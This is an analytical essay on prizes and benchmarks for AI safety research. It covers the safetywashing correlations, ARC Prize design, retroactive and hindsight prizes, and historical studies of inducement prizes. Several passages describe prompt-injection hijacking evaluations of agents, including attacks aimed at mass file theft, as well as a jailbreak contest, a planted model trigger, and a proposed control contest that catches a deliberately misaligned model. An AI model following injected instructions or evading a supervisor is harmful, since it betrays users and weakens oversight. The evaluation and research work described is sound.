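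AgentDojo needed repairs and harder attacks. In each of its scenarios, an agent starts on a legitimate task, such as dealing with email, and comes across text that tells it to do something harmful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding new dangers, including mass theft of a user's files. The strongest of the original attacks had succeeded 11 percent of the time. Attacks that CAISI and British testers designed specifically for the model being tested succeeded 81 percent of the time, on tasks they had not used to design the attacks. Anyone relying on the first number would have thought the agent fairly safe. But the public benchmark gave CAISI something to correct, and the improved version is public too. Hendrycks and Woodside had already written that solving a benchmark doesn't mean the problem is solved, and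 that researchers must then build another benchmark.

### Outsiders and favouritism

A public score also lets people without a reputation win, whereas an unknown theorist first has to persuade somebody to read a long argument. In a contest to hijack AI agents, the security company Gray Swan paid thousands of dollars to people it listed only by names such as "zardav" and "Bob1", based on how many of their attacks worked. A scored problem doesn't need human entrants either, and Anthropic has tried automated researchers on one.

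SafeBench provides weaker support for this point. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, students built Cybench, but under three Stanford professors, though BioLP-bench had a single author. Building a good benchmark seems to take more time and backing than attacking one, so a prize for new measures may be less open to outsiders than a leaderboard.

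Scores may also limit favouritism. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain of "safety by association", in which people accept ordinary capability research as safety research because a famous safety researcher or team produced it. A computer can rank entries without using their authors' names. Someone still has to choose the test, though, and that choice can favour an insider's subject.

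### When a safety score measures capability

The hardest objection to measurable targets is that a higher score on a safety test may show only that the model is more capable. This objection comes from the same paper, which Hendrycks co-wrote. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as safety gains.

They took 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of data varies most, gave each model a single capability score that accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

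ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A value near 1 means more capable models nearly always rank higher on safety, and a negative value means they tend to rank lower. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 0.4 as low. The average correlation between the capability tests was 0.675.

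| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on overseeing stronger AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
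| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined, including TruthfulQA, correlated closely with general capability. A prize for the best TruthfulQA score would therefore mostly have rewarded whoever could afford the biggest model.

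Sometimes a safety measure tracks general capability because of its formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Suppose a weak model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, while a strong one is right 90 percent of the time but always reports 80 percent. The weak model is perfectly calibrated, but the strong one does better on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better. The weak model gets 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, while the strong model gets 0.9 × 0.1 plus a penalty of 0.1² for its miscalibration, or 0.10. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between capability and performance on the Brier score, but the correlation was 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

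A simple partial remedy is for a prize to require every entrant to defend the same model, so that a stronger model can't explain a better score. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such a practice by convention, because similar conventions have faded, but a sponsor can write it into the rules.

Ren and colleagues also concluded from their results that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. For most of the research areas, they listed plausible arguments on both sides and showed that these poorly predicted the correlations with capability. On robustness, for example, one argument was that smarter systems would naturally stop falling for simple tricks, and another was that attackers would improve as fast as defenders. Scores on older tests of misleading text did correlate with capability, at up to 0.82, but resistance to jailbreaks did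 not. They accept that speculation can identify possible failures, such as those involving corrigibility.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The correlations count against anyone who claimed to know by argument alone which tests would be independent of capability. We can't infer from them whether a superintelligence would resist correction, because none of the tests involved one. Theorists could also cite MT-Bench in their own favour, as a case where researchers replaced a hard concept, alignment, with something easy to score.

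### Correlations since 2024

Later work suggests that newer tests of behaviour are less correlated with capability, though the problem remains. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models use dangerous tools and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) ranked 18 models and suggested that improving reasoning alone may erode safety.

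A low correlation with capability doesn't establish what a test measures. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the benchmarks that had passed Ren and colleagues' check and found that most of them hardly correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. By contrast, Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour, such as honesty, tended to do well on the others. That may be partly because the same AI judge and five-point scale were used throughout. It is also unclear how much of the pattern was due to capability, since the four Qwen3 models finished in order of size but Mistral's largest model came last, below its smallest.

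In the most careful check, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models mark which records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. A sponsor who checked a proposed target on only a handful of models could easily misjudge how closely it tracks general knowledge.

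R-Judge's main score also had an obvious flaw. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, did better. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, so it measures something besides capability, although both tests are about complying with harmful requests. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison and was also among the weakest on hard science questions, so its score may be partly due to incompetence.

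Ren and colleagues recommend tests that separate safety from capability. A prize that followed their advice would be much harder to win simply by using a bigger model, but it would also leave out the danger that comes from capability itself. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet on nearly every measure, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If a new model acts recklessly half as often per task as its predecessor, but people give it four times as many tasks where recklessness could do serious harm, its safety score improves while the expected number of reckless acts on those tasks doubles.

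## The case that the fault lies in contest design

People who blame contest design accept that a single score can mislead, but say a sponsor doesn't have to award all its money based on one. It can also pay for partial results, or have judges read the work and decide years later. The right design depends on the subject, and Delaney suggests quite different prizes for different parts of AI safety.

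Delaney favours a detailed technical target for hardware that would let outsiders verify what a data centre is doing. A sponsor might promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. For AI control, entrants might build a supervisor from a weak model and try to catch a stronger, deliberately misaligned model doing harm, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computation. Delaney doubts that anyone can write such a target for alignment, so the suggestions there rely on judges. One is a regular prize for the best paper, perhaps closed to staff at the leading AI companies, whom cash would motivate less. Another is a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had solved alignment. Delaney wouldn't rely on the grand prize alone, because progress will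 probably come in many increments.

Even a precise target can go out of date. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tampered with a model and offered $50,000 to people who could work out its hidden trigger. Answers to that problem are easy to check, but Delaney thinks interpretability could change direction so quickly that a prize tied to one approach would matter much less a year later. So a sponsor who wants long-horizon work will probably need more than a better test.

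### Paying for partial results

A prize that pays only at the end gives entrants a reason to hide early results, failed approaches and useful tools, since a rival could use them to win. Several teams may then spend months on the same intermediate step. Delaney proposes smaller prizes along the way for promising failures, and for partial results if the winners share their findings.

A sponsor who paid for promising failures could have helped Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who gave up on a hard problem because she had no results. She could have written up which approaches don't work and why, and perhaps stayed another year. But someone would have to distinguish promising failures from ordinary ones, and theorists who disagree about which problems matter will also disagree about what counts as partial progress.

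The ARC Prize, a contest on reasoning puzzles rather than safety, uses a version of this design. In one of its 2026 competitions, AI agents play unfamiliar games without being told the rules. ARC Prize (2026) offered a $37,500 milestone prize for the best open-source entries up to the end of June. The research group Tufa Labs came first, published its code, and reported that hand-built tools had made its agent play worse, a result that competitors usually have little reason to share with each other.

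Tufa Labs went on to win the whole competition with a score of 72.56 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, December 2026). Publishing in June evidently didn't stop it from winning, though other teams might reasonably be more cautious. The competition also had a $700,000 grand prize, which nobody won. A team that thought early publication would lower its chance of winning the grand prize by five percentage points would give up $35,000 in expected winnings by publishing, nearly as much as the milestone prize.

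The milestone did less to encourage variety. ARC Prize wanted to inspire people to try new ideas, but it ranked the entries by score. The second- and third-place teams built similar agents using the same official template and language model. The third-place team had added a lot of extra machinery, then switched it off for its best run.

There is also a theoretical reason to worry about spreading the money around. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which entrants can raise their scores in two ways. Creative effort means finding new approaches, and it pays off more for people with more expertise. Mechanistic effort means following known procedures, such as trying thousands of settings for a program, and it pays off equally for everyone. An entrant's average performance is

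μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ),

where a is creative effort, θ is the entrant's ability, b is mechanistic effort and γ is the capability of the available AI tools. The sponsor wants creative effort but sees only the performance. Qiu and colleagues define manipulation as the additional mechanistic effort that people put in because they are competing, compared with what they would do alone. They prove that weaker entrants manipulate and stronger ones don't, and that a steeper prize, with more of the money going to the top, draws more creative effort from the whole field.

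A simpler example shows how steepness can matter. Ten entrants compete for $100,000. All of them can tune their entries with almost no effort, so luck decides the order among tuned entries. Any of them can also spend $30,000 worth of time on a new idea that is certain to beat tuning. If the top five share the money equally, a new idea can earn at most $20,000, so nobody works on one. If the winner takes everything, a lone entrant with a new idea can expect $100,000. Up to three entrants can profitably pursue new ideas, because three entrants with new ideas can each expect about $33,000.

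Delaney's intermediate prizes flatten the rewards, so the two proposals seem to conflict, but how much they conflict depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, an entrant's performance depends only on their own effort and ability and on the AI tools. Nobody can benefit from a rival's published finding, so the model leaves out the main advantage Delaney claims for intermediate prizes. Qiu and colleagues also assume the sponsor has no use for mechanistic effort, but a sponsor of safety research might value it, since someone has to run the known attacks on each new AI model.

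It matters more for the dispute about bias that creative effort always raises the score in the model. In a jailbreak prize, a cleverer defence would raise the score, but a better definition of corrigibility wouldn't. Making the prize steeper could therefore discourage entrants from gaming it and still give nobody a reason to work on corrigibility.

To test the model, Qiu and colleagues had a language model count the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger entrants used more creative techniques than weaker ones, about 50 percent more by one comparison and about twice as many by another, but similar numbers of mechanistic ones. That supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but it doesn't show how steeper prizes affect either kind. The competitions also took place before ChatGPT's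 release in late 2022. Qiu and colleagues find that once AI tools are good enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort and the scores no longer show who is able. A contest in 2026 may be much closer to that point than the ones they studied.

A sponsor could combine the two proposals by keeping the final prize steep and awarding the intermediate ones for findings that other teams can use, regardless of the finder's rank. The sponsor would then need judges to decide which findings are useful.

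### A judged prize beside the scored one

The ARC Prize also has a separate prize for papers. Each of the contest's original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. Ordinary people can solve these puzzles, but they were long hard for AI systems. In 2025 the contest switched to a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. The organisers keep 120 of its puzzles private and use them to decide the final scores.

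The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, and those for 2026 from Faisal.

| Year | Teams | Papers | Top score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About as many as in 2025 | 47 | Not yet in use |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 90 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | 8,466 across two competitions | 708 | 91.25% |

In 2025 the best paper won $50,000, twice what the team with the top score, NVARC, received. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau wrote the paper, which was on tiny recursive networks. These have only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and they solve a puzzle by starting from a rough answer and revising it up to 16 times. The method solved 45 percent of the older puzzles but only 8 percent of the new ones. A contest that paid only for scores would have given little to an approach like this, which is interesting for how much such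 a small network can do.

If paper prizes help a field, later contest winners ought to use the ideas in the prize-winning papers. NVARC's winning entry included components based on the tiny recursive network, according to ARC Prize (2025). But the competition closed on 3 November, before the judges had chosen the best papers, so the network's paper award can't be why NVARC used it. Chollet and colleagues describe NVARC's entry mainly as a development of 2024's top-scoring entry, with a lot of synthetic training data.

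The pattern continued in 2026. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver that uses no neural networks. Combined with NVARC's published program, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. Faisal also mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent. It resembles the small networks that the judges rewarded in 2025, but its designers may have got the idea elsewhere. So far there is better evidence that entrants build on earlier high scorers than on earlier prize-winning papers. Entrants can build on high scorers' work because ARC Prize makes them all publish their code before they receive an official score on the private puzzles. This rule goes further than Delaney's proposal, since it applies even to entrants who win nothing.

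The paper prize still depends partly on the leaderboard score. The judges mark each paper from 0 to 5 on six criteria and take the average. In 2025, ARC Prize's criteria included the entry's accuracy on the leaderboard and how much the paper raised the chance that anyone would reach 85 percent. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize*, an early version of the 2026 terms, says that the award is for conceptual progress and that an entry needs no high score to be eligible. However, it keeps the same criteria and reserves $375,000 of the $450,000 for papers with an average above 4.5. A paper with full marks on the other five criteria would average about 4.2 if it got 0 for accuracy, and would need more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy to get above 4.5.

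The organisers did move more money toward judged work. In 2025 they had offered a grand prize for accuracy, which nobody won. The 2026 terms, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, offer a $275,000 grand prize for the best written account of a solution, again judged on six criteria. They also offer $275,000 to the eight highest scorers and a $150,000 bonus for reaching 85 percent. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported, and also had the highest score. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000 out of nearly $1 million. The best solution may well have deserved the write-up award too, but the judged prize that year mostly added to the winnings of the person who was already first.

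These results are also a weak test of the claim about steep prizes. The top scorer's share of the leaderboard money fell from half in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, while the winning score nearly quadrupled. But the total prize money also grew several times over, and AI models improved a great deal. Tufa Labs credited much of its progress in the games competition to better models.

A sponsor who copied this design for corrigibility would have to drop the two criteria that refer to the leaderboard. The remaining criteria, whether an idea is general, new, complete and well explained, could apply to any paper, so the sponsor would be running a juried prize. The Alignment Research Center's contest on random networks keeps the link to a score, because AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* require each write-up to refer to an entry that the contest has already graded. Paying for papers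 as well as scores is a good way to reward an original approach to a problem that already has a test, but it helps much less when there is no test.

Adding a paper prize also doesn't stop the score from becoming less reliable over time. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being told it, and concluded that the model had probably been trained on many similar puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles private gives less protection if they are too similar to the public ones. The organisers have responded by repeatedly replacing the test. They introduced the games in 2026, and Faisal reports that they are now preparing a fourth version, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

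### Paying for work already done

A retroactive prize doesn't require organizers to design a test or describe the winning entry in advance, so it suits conceptual work better than any contest with a leaderboard. Max Harms has tried retroactive prizes on a small scale through the Corrigibility Research Fund, where they totaled $75,000 by September 2026.

The Corrigibility Research Fund is only partly retroactive. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms promised at least $200,000 for 2026, about half of it for prizes recognising work done that year, and told anyone interested in corrigibility that it was a good time to start. Researchers who read this knew that prizes were available but not what work would win them.

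The multitask model gives a rough idea of how large such a prize has to be. In the earlier example, where the two kinds of work interfere at g = 0.5, a prize of b = 0.5 per unit of scored work cut conceptual effort from 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose another sponsor pays c per unit of conceptual work. The researcher's second condition becomes e₂ + g·e₁ = 1 + c, and conceptual effort returns to 0.67 when c = g·b, which here is 0.25. Scored effort falls from 1.33 to 1.17, still well above its original 0.67. In this example, a prize for conceptual work at half the rate of the scored prize is enough to keep conceptual effort at its original level.

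That calculation assumes that researchers count on getting the money. If they expect the judge to recognise only half of the good conceptual work, the prize has to be twice as large to have the same effect. With one judge, they also have to guess one person's taste. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms describes a long career in alignment research but no earlier experience of making grants. That remark is about the fund's grants, but Harms also decides its prizes. A single judge does make the prize cheap to run, and lets the fund reward work that a committee might find too odd.

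Prize money arrives after the work is finished, which is a harder problem to fix. Many people want to be paid first. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, more than 100 applicants asked the fund for about $2.5 million in total. Harms could support only eight of them, with $132,000, and thought many of the others deserved funding. Delaney's advice to combine prizes with up-front funding seems right, and Harms's fund does that.

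Some of the prize money will also go to people who would have done the same work anyway, as Delaney admits about prizes in general. A first round of retroactive awards can hardly avoid this, because its winners finished their work before they could have known about it. The round can influence only later work, and only if other researchers expect more rounds.

### Judging the same year ten times

A single award made soon after the work appears may still miss research whose value takes years to show. A commenter on Delaney's post proposed a "Rolling Hindsight prize" that would judge the same work repeatedly. It would cover contributions made in ten successive years, starting in 2027. For each of those years, a new jury would meet annually over the following ten years. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most in the year under review to make things go well, or split the money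 among several projects.

There is one prize for each combination of contribution year (1 to 10) and delay before judging (1 to 10 years), which makes 100 prizes of $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. Each prize is paid when its delay ends. The first is paid in year 2, for work done in year 1. Payments peak at $100 million in year 11, when ten prizes are due, one for each contribution year. They then decline to a final $10 million in year 20.

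This design is aimed more directly at long-horizon work than any other. Suppose a theoretical paper has a 20 percent chance of impressing any one jury. If the ten juries judged independently, the chance that at least one would reward it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because later jurors would know what earlier ones had chosen, and a whole field can share the same blind spot for a decade. But later jurors would also know more about how AI had turned out. Delaney adds that when any late prize is judged, advanced AI systems might be able to do much of the evaluation, which would save experts' time.

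The commenter thinks the whole scheme depends on choosing the jurors and getting them to explain what they would count as making things go well. Jurors who are famous or have published their views might give researchers enough guidance. But the more clearly the jurors explain themselves, the more researchers will tailor their work to the jurors' views. "Making things go well" is also an extremely broad goal, so a theorist would be competing with diplomats, engineers and company executives. If 10,000 people had an equal claim to the $100 million for a given year, each could expect $10,000.

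They would also have to wait for it. Delaney had argued that if investment returns are very high, a funder does much better by paying prizes later than by making grants now, perhaps more than twice as well. In reply, another commenter pointed out that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million a year from now. The reply did not address the hindsight prize, but it applies even more strongly there because that prize would pay up to ten years late.

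The sponsor needs the full $1 billion only if the fund earns nothing before it is paid out. At a return of 10 percent a year, the sponsor could cover every payment by setting aside about $378 million at the start. But researchers who discount the future at 10 percent would also value the series of prizes at $378 million, so the sponsor gets no extra incentive for its money. To a researcher finishing a piece of work, the $100 million offered for that year is worth about $61 million at a discount rate of 10 percent, and only about $10 million if invested money doubles every year.

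Most researchers probably discount future money more heavily than a foundation does, because they have rent to pay now and no bank will lend against a prize from a jury that doesn't exist yet. They may also doubt that the sponsor will still be solvent in year 20. Delaney recommends using a reputable fund with a very low risk of bankruptcy, which would ease that doubt but wouldn't help researchers cover their expenses in the meantime.

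## Do prizes change what researchers work on?

A prize may draw researchers from other problems or newcomers from other fields, or it may pay people for work they were already doing. To find out how common each case is, evaluators have to compare what entrants did with what they would have done without the prize. Williams calls this kind of comparison the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes.

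There are few good estimates of how prizes affect what researchers work on. Challenge Works, which designs prizes and presumably wants to show that they work, describes the evidence on their causal effects as "still emerging". One reason is that sponsors tailor each prize so closely to its problem that researchers struggle to compare prizes. When a reader of *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* sent in a list of further studies, the reviewers replied that most seemed to be theory or modelling.

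### A century of farm machinery

The most direct evidence on inducement prizes comes from British farming. Between 1839 and 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered money and medals for better machinery at its annual shows, and it usually published the list of prizes a year ahead. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched 15,032 entries, of which 1,986 won awards, with British patent records. The Society's engineers tested harvesters on working farms and used an instrument to measure how hard a team had to pull each plough. They also withheld prizes when no entry was good enough, as they did with the gold medal for sheaf-binding machines in 1877. An improved version of one of the losing machines won that medal the next year.

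The prizes attracted entrants. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a category of machine was associated with 7 percent more entrants, and each additional medal with 12 percent more. But the Society may have offered prizes in categories that were already busy, which would produce the same pattern. The years from 1856 to 1872 provide a better test, because the Society then rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year schedule, regardless of what inventors were excited about.

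In those years, an additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in its category and 18 percent more of the patents that inventors later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1 percent. The medal estimates are less reliable than they appear. They lose statistical significance when Brunt and colleagues also account for the money on offer, and the researchers found no clear effect on patents over the full century.

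Brunt and colleagues tracked repeat entrants to check whether inventors were only moving from one kind of machine to another. Of 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those switched out of the category where they had started. If prizes were causing inventors to switch, they should have switched more often when another category offered a prize. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of this, either among entrants or among everyone who patented farm machinery.

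Patents also rose among inventors who never entered a competition. For them, a gold medal was associated with 36 percent more renewed patents in its category. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors everywhere learned from the prize list which machines needed improvement. Counting entrants could therefore understate diversion, because a prize could influence many people who never enter.

In the abstract of their 2011 working paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas wrote that redirection could not explain the boost to innovation. They weakened this in the abstract of the published article (2012), writing that redirection explains the boost "only partly". With only 95 switchers, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some inventors may also have held back an idea until its category came up, which would make the prizes look more productive than they were.

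The larger difficulty in applying this to AI safety is that every category was farm machinery. An engineer who switched from ploughs to threshing machines was still working on a problem that the Society could test in a field. The worry about safety prizes is that people will leave problems that have no test for problems that do. The entries and patents can't show this kind of move because they cover only testable problems. A chemist who abandoned a theory of soil fertility to build a better reaper would appear in the data only as a new entrant.

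Another historical study, *Prestige and Profit*, suggests that some of the most capable people ignore prizes. It examines several thousand inducement prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, and reports that inventors whose work was valuable in the marketplace typically patented it and bypassed the prizes. They had to choose because the Society at first refused to reward patented inventions. A safety researcher on a good salary at an AI company may be in a similar position. The people most likely to change direction for a prize are those with few other ways to get paid. Corrigibility research has plenty of them, judging by how many applicants Harms's fund had to turn away.

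### Prizes that bring in outsiders

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied a modern inducement prize, the Progressive Automotive X Prize, while it was running. The prize offered $10 million for clean cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. The researchers watched the main events, interviewed teams and organisers, and surveyed participants several times.

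At the start, 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). The teams included start-ups, families, racing enthusiasts and high-school teams, and some members came from finance or the life sciences. Members and their friends and relatives provided most of the money. Together the teams spent far more than the purse, and three each spent more than they could have won. Many said they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive.

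This is the best evidence here that prizes add people to a field without taking them away from important work. A high-school team, for example, would not otherwise have been doing fundamental research on batteries. But the study covers only one prize and has no comparison group, and the surveys recorded why people entered but not what they gave up to do so. Some of the university engineers may well have put aside useful work.

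It is also unclear how far AI safety can draw on the same kind of crowd. A family can build a car in a garage, and anyone with a computer can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so a jailbreaking contest can probably attract many newcomers. A contest on the inner workings of large models requires more training, so it would probably divert existing researchers from other safety problems instead.

Involving outsiders also takes work and money. The organisers of the car prize had planned one class and one race, but they ended up with two classes and added two more races. Murray told MIT News that governments tend to overlook the cost of running a prize. If a sponsor's staff and judges are themselves safety researchers, running the prize also diverts their time from research, and a count of entrants would not include that.

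### What honours and long appointments suggest

Two larger studies measure changes in research direction much more carefully, but neither is about inducement prizes, so they apply to the dispute only by analogy.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes, such as the Turing Award, which were given about 2,900 times in total between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. For each topic, they found five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the prize but had no prize themselves, and compared what happened over the next ten years.

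| Measure, ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Scientists continuing to work on the topic | 55% more |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% more |
| Highly cited scientists from the wider discipline | 47% more |

Some of this must be movement between topics, because only 46 percent of the scientists new to a prizewinning topic were publishing for the first time. The rest had already been working on something else. The study doesn't measure what their previous topics lost.

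Jin and colleagues call these relationships non-causal. Matching topics on past growth can't rule out that prize committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow. The link between prizes and topics is also imprecise, because a chemist who wins for one discovery may have ten papers on several other subjects. And about 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. Still, the gap between prizewinning topics and their matches opened within a year of the award and then widened. Among the topics with American federal health grants, Jin and colleagues found no increase in grants that could explain the gap.

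If the relationship is partly causal, a prize's prestige can influence what a field works on after the money is gone. Prizes with money were associated with more growth than prizes without, but after adjustment the difference in citation growth was only about 2 percent. How recent the winning work was mattered more. In the British farm data, medals also seemed to increase patents more than cash did. A small jailbreak prize with a famous name might therefore shift more research than the prize money would suggest. So might a small prize for corrigibility, which is encouraging for sponsors like Harms.

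The second study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), compares two ways of paying scientists in advance. It followed American biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators from 1993 to 1995. The Institute, which supports "people, not projects", usually appointed them for five years, treated the first review leniently, and gave anyone it dropped two more years of money. The comparison group were scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but depended mainly on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those grants typically last three to five years, specify what the project will deliver, and are hard to renew after a failure.

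Azoulay and colleagues begin with the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised him to drop a project on altering specific genes in mammals, but he put nearly all his effort into it and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. They note that his persistence may be unusual, so a better test is to look at what happens when reviewers don't push scientists toward safer projects.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 Hughes investigators with a group of scientists weighted to resemble them. They estimated that the appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most cited 1 percent. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. Their topics changed more than those of the comparison group, and their subject keywords were newer.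 The two groups' output looked similar for the first three years, and the gap appeared only after four or five.

Like a scored prize, an NIH grant ties money to a result that someone specified beforehand. A prize is harsher on failure than an NIH grant, but it lets entrants change their method freely, which NIH grants restrict. A six-month contest would also end well before a benefit like the one in this study could appear. The study draws on Manso's theory that exploration requires both tolerance of early failure and a reward for eventual success. A large prize with a distant deadline offers the reward, but someone else has to fund the failed attempts.

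Selection or funding could also explain the results. The Institute chose people who were already doing exceptionally well, and it may have recognised who was ready to try something new. It also gave them generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more than scientists with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues think selection is unlikely to explain everything, partly because universities nominate candidates, who can't apply for themselves. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the effect came from the Institute's patience and how much from its money.

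### Winner-take-all contests and risky methods

Even if prizes favour measurable results, they don't necessarily favour incremental ones. When only the winner gets paid, an entrant may do better with a risky method than with a dependable one.

Suppose ten teams compete on a test marked out of 100. A standard method always scores 70. A new one scores 90 a fifth of the time and 40 otherwise, so it averages 50. If the sponsor paid for every point, all ten teams would use the standard method. In a winner-take-all contest where everyone uses the standard method, each team has a 10 percent chance of winning, and a team that switches to the new method raises its chance to 20 percent. Not every team will switch, though. If the other nine teams all used the new method, a team with the standard one would win whenever all nine scored 40, which happens about 13 percent of the time.

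A sponsor who needs only one good answer also benefits from many attempts. If each entrant has a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough, 15 independent entrants have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one, and 20 have a 33 percent chance. But each entrant is less likely to win when there are more competitors, and so may not try as hard.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder divided the entrants for each problem among virtual rooms, usually of 15 to 20 people. Room sizes varied largely by accident, partly because some people signed up and never appeared. The researchers used this variation to compare 9,661 room results on 645 problems and see how results on the same problem changed when a room had one more competitor.

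Some of the problems belonged to a single, familiar type. In one, solvers had to calculate how many playing cards must be stacked to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the submissions were correct. Other problems combined several types, so nobody had a standard method for them. One about basketball tactics drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. 338 people opened it and 47 solved it.

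| Effect of one more competitor | Average score in the room | Top score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Problems of a single type | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems that combine types | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

Rooms had an average score of 283 and an average top score of 314, so these effects are modest. But Boudreau and colleagues found that they clearly differed by type of problem, with a larger field lowering the best result on routine problems and slightly raising it on uncertain ones. This is a good argument for letting anyone enter if a sponsor wants an unexpected defence against jailbreaks.

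The TopCoder study is weaker evidence against the worry about conceptual work. On TopCoder, people were uncertain how to reach a correct answer, but an automatic system could recognise one. With corrigibility, researchers don't agree on what a correct answer would be. The study also begins after people have chosen a contest, so it doesn't show what else they might have done that day. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and TopCoder's managers saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. So winner-take-all prizes can make measurable research bolder without making anyone more likely to work on a problem that has no measure.

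### What sponsors have chosen to reward

The table lists known AI safety prizes that were open or paid out in 2025 and 2026. It is not exhaustive. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Sponsor and prize | Money | What it rewards | How the winner is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martian, interpretability prize | $1 million | Interpretability research | — |
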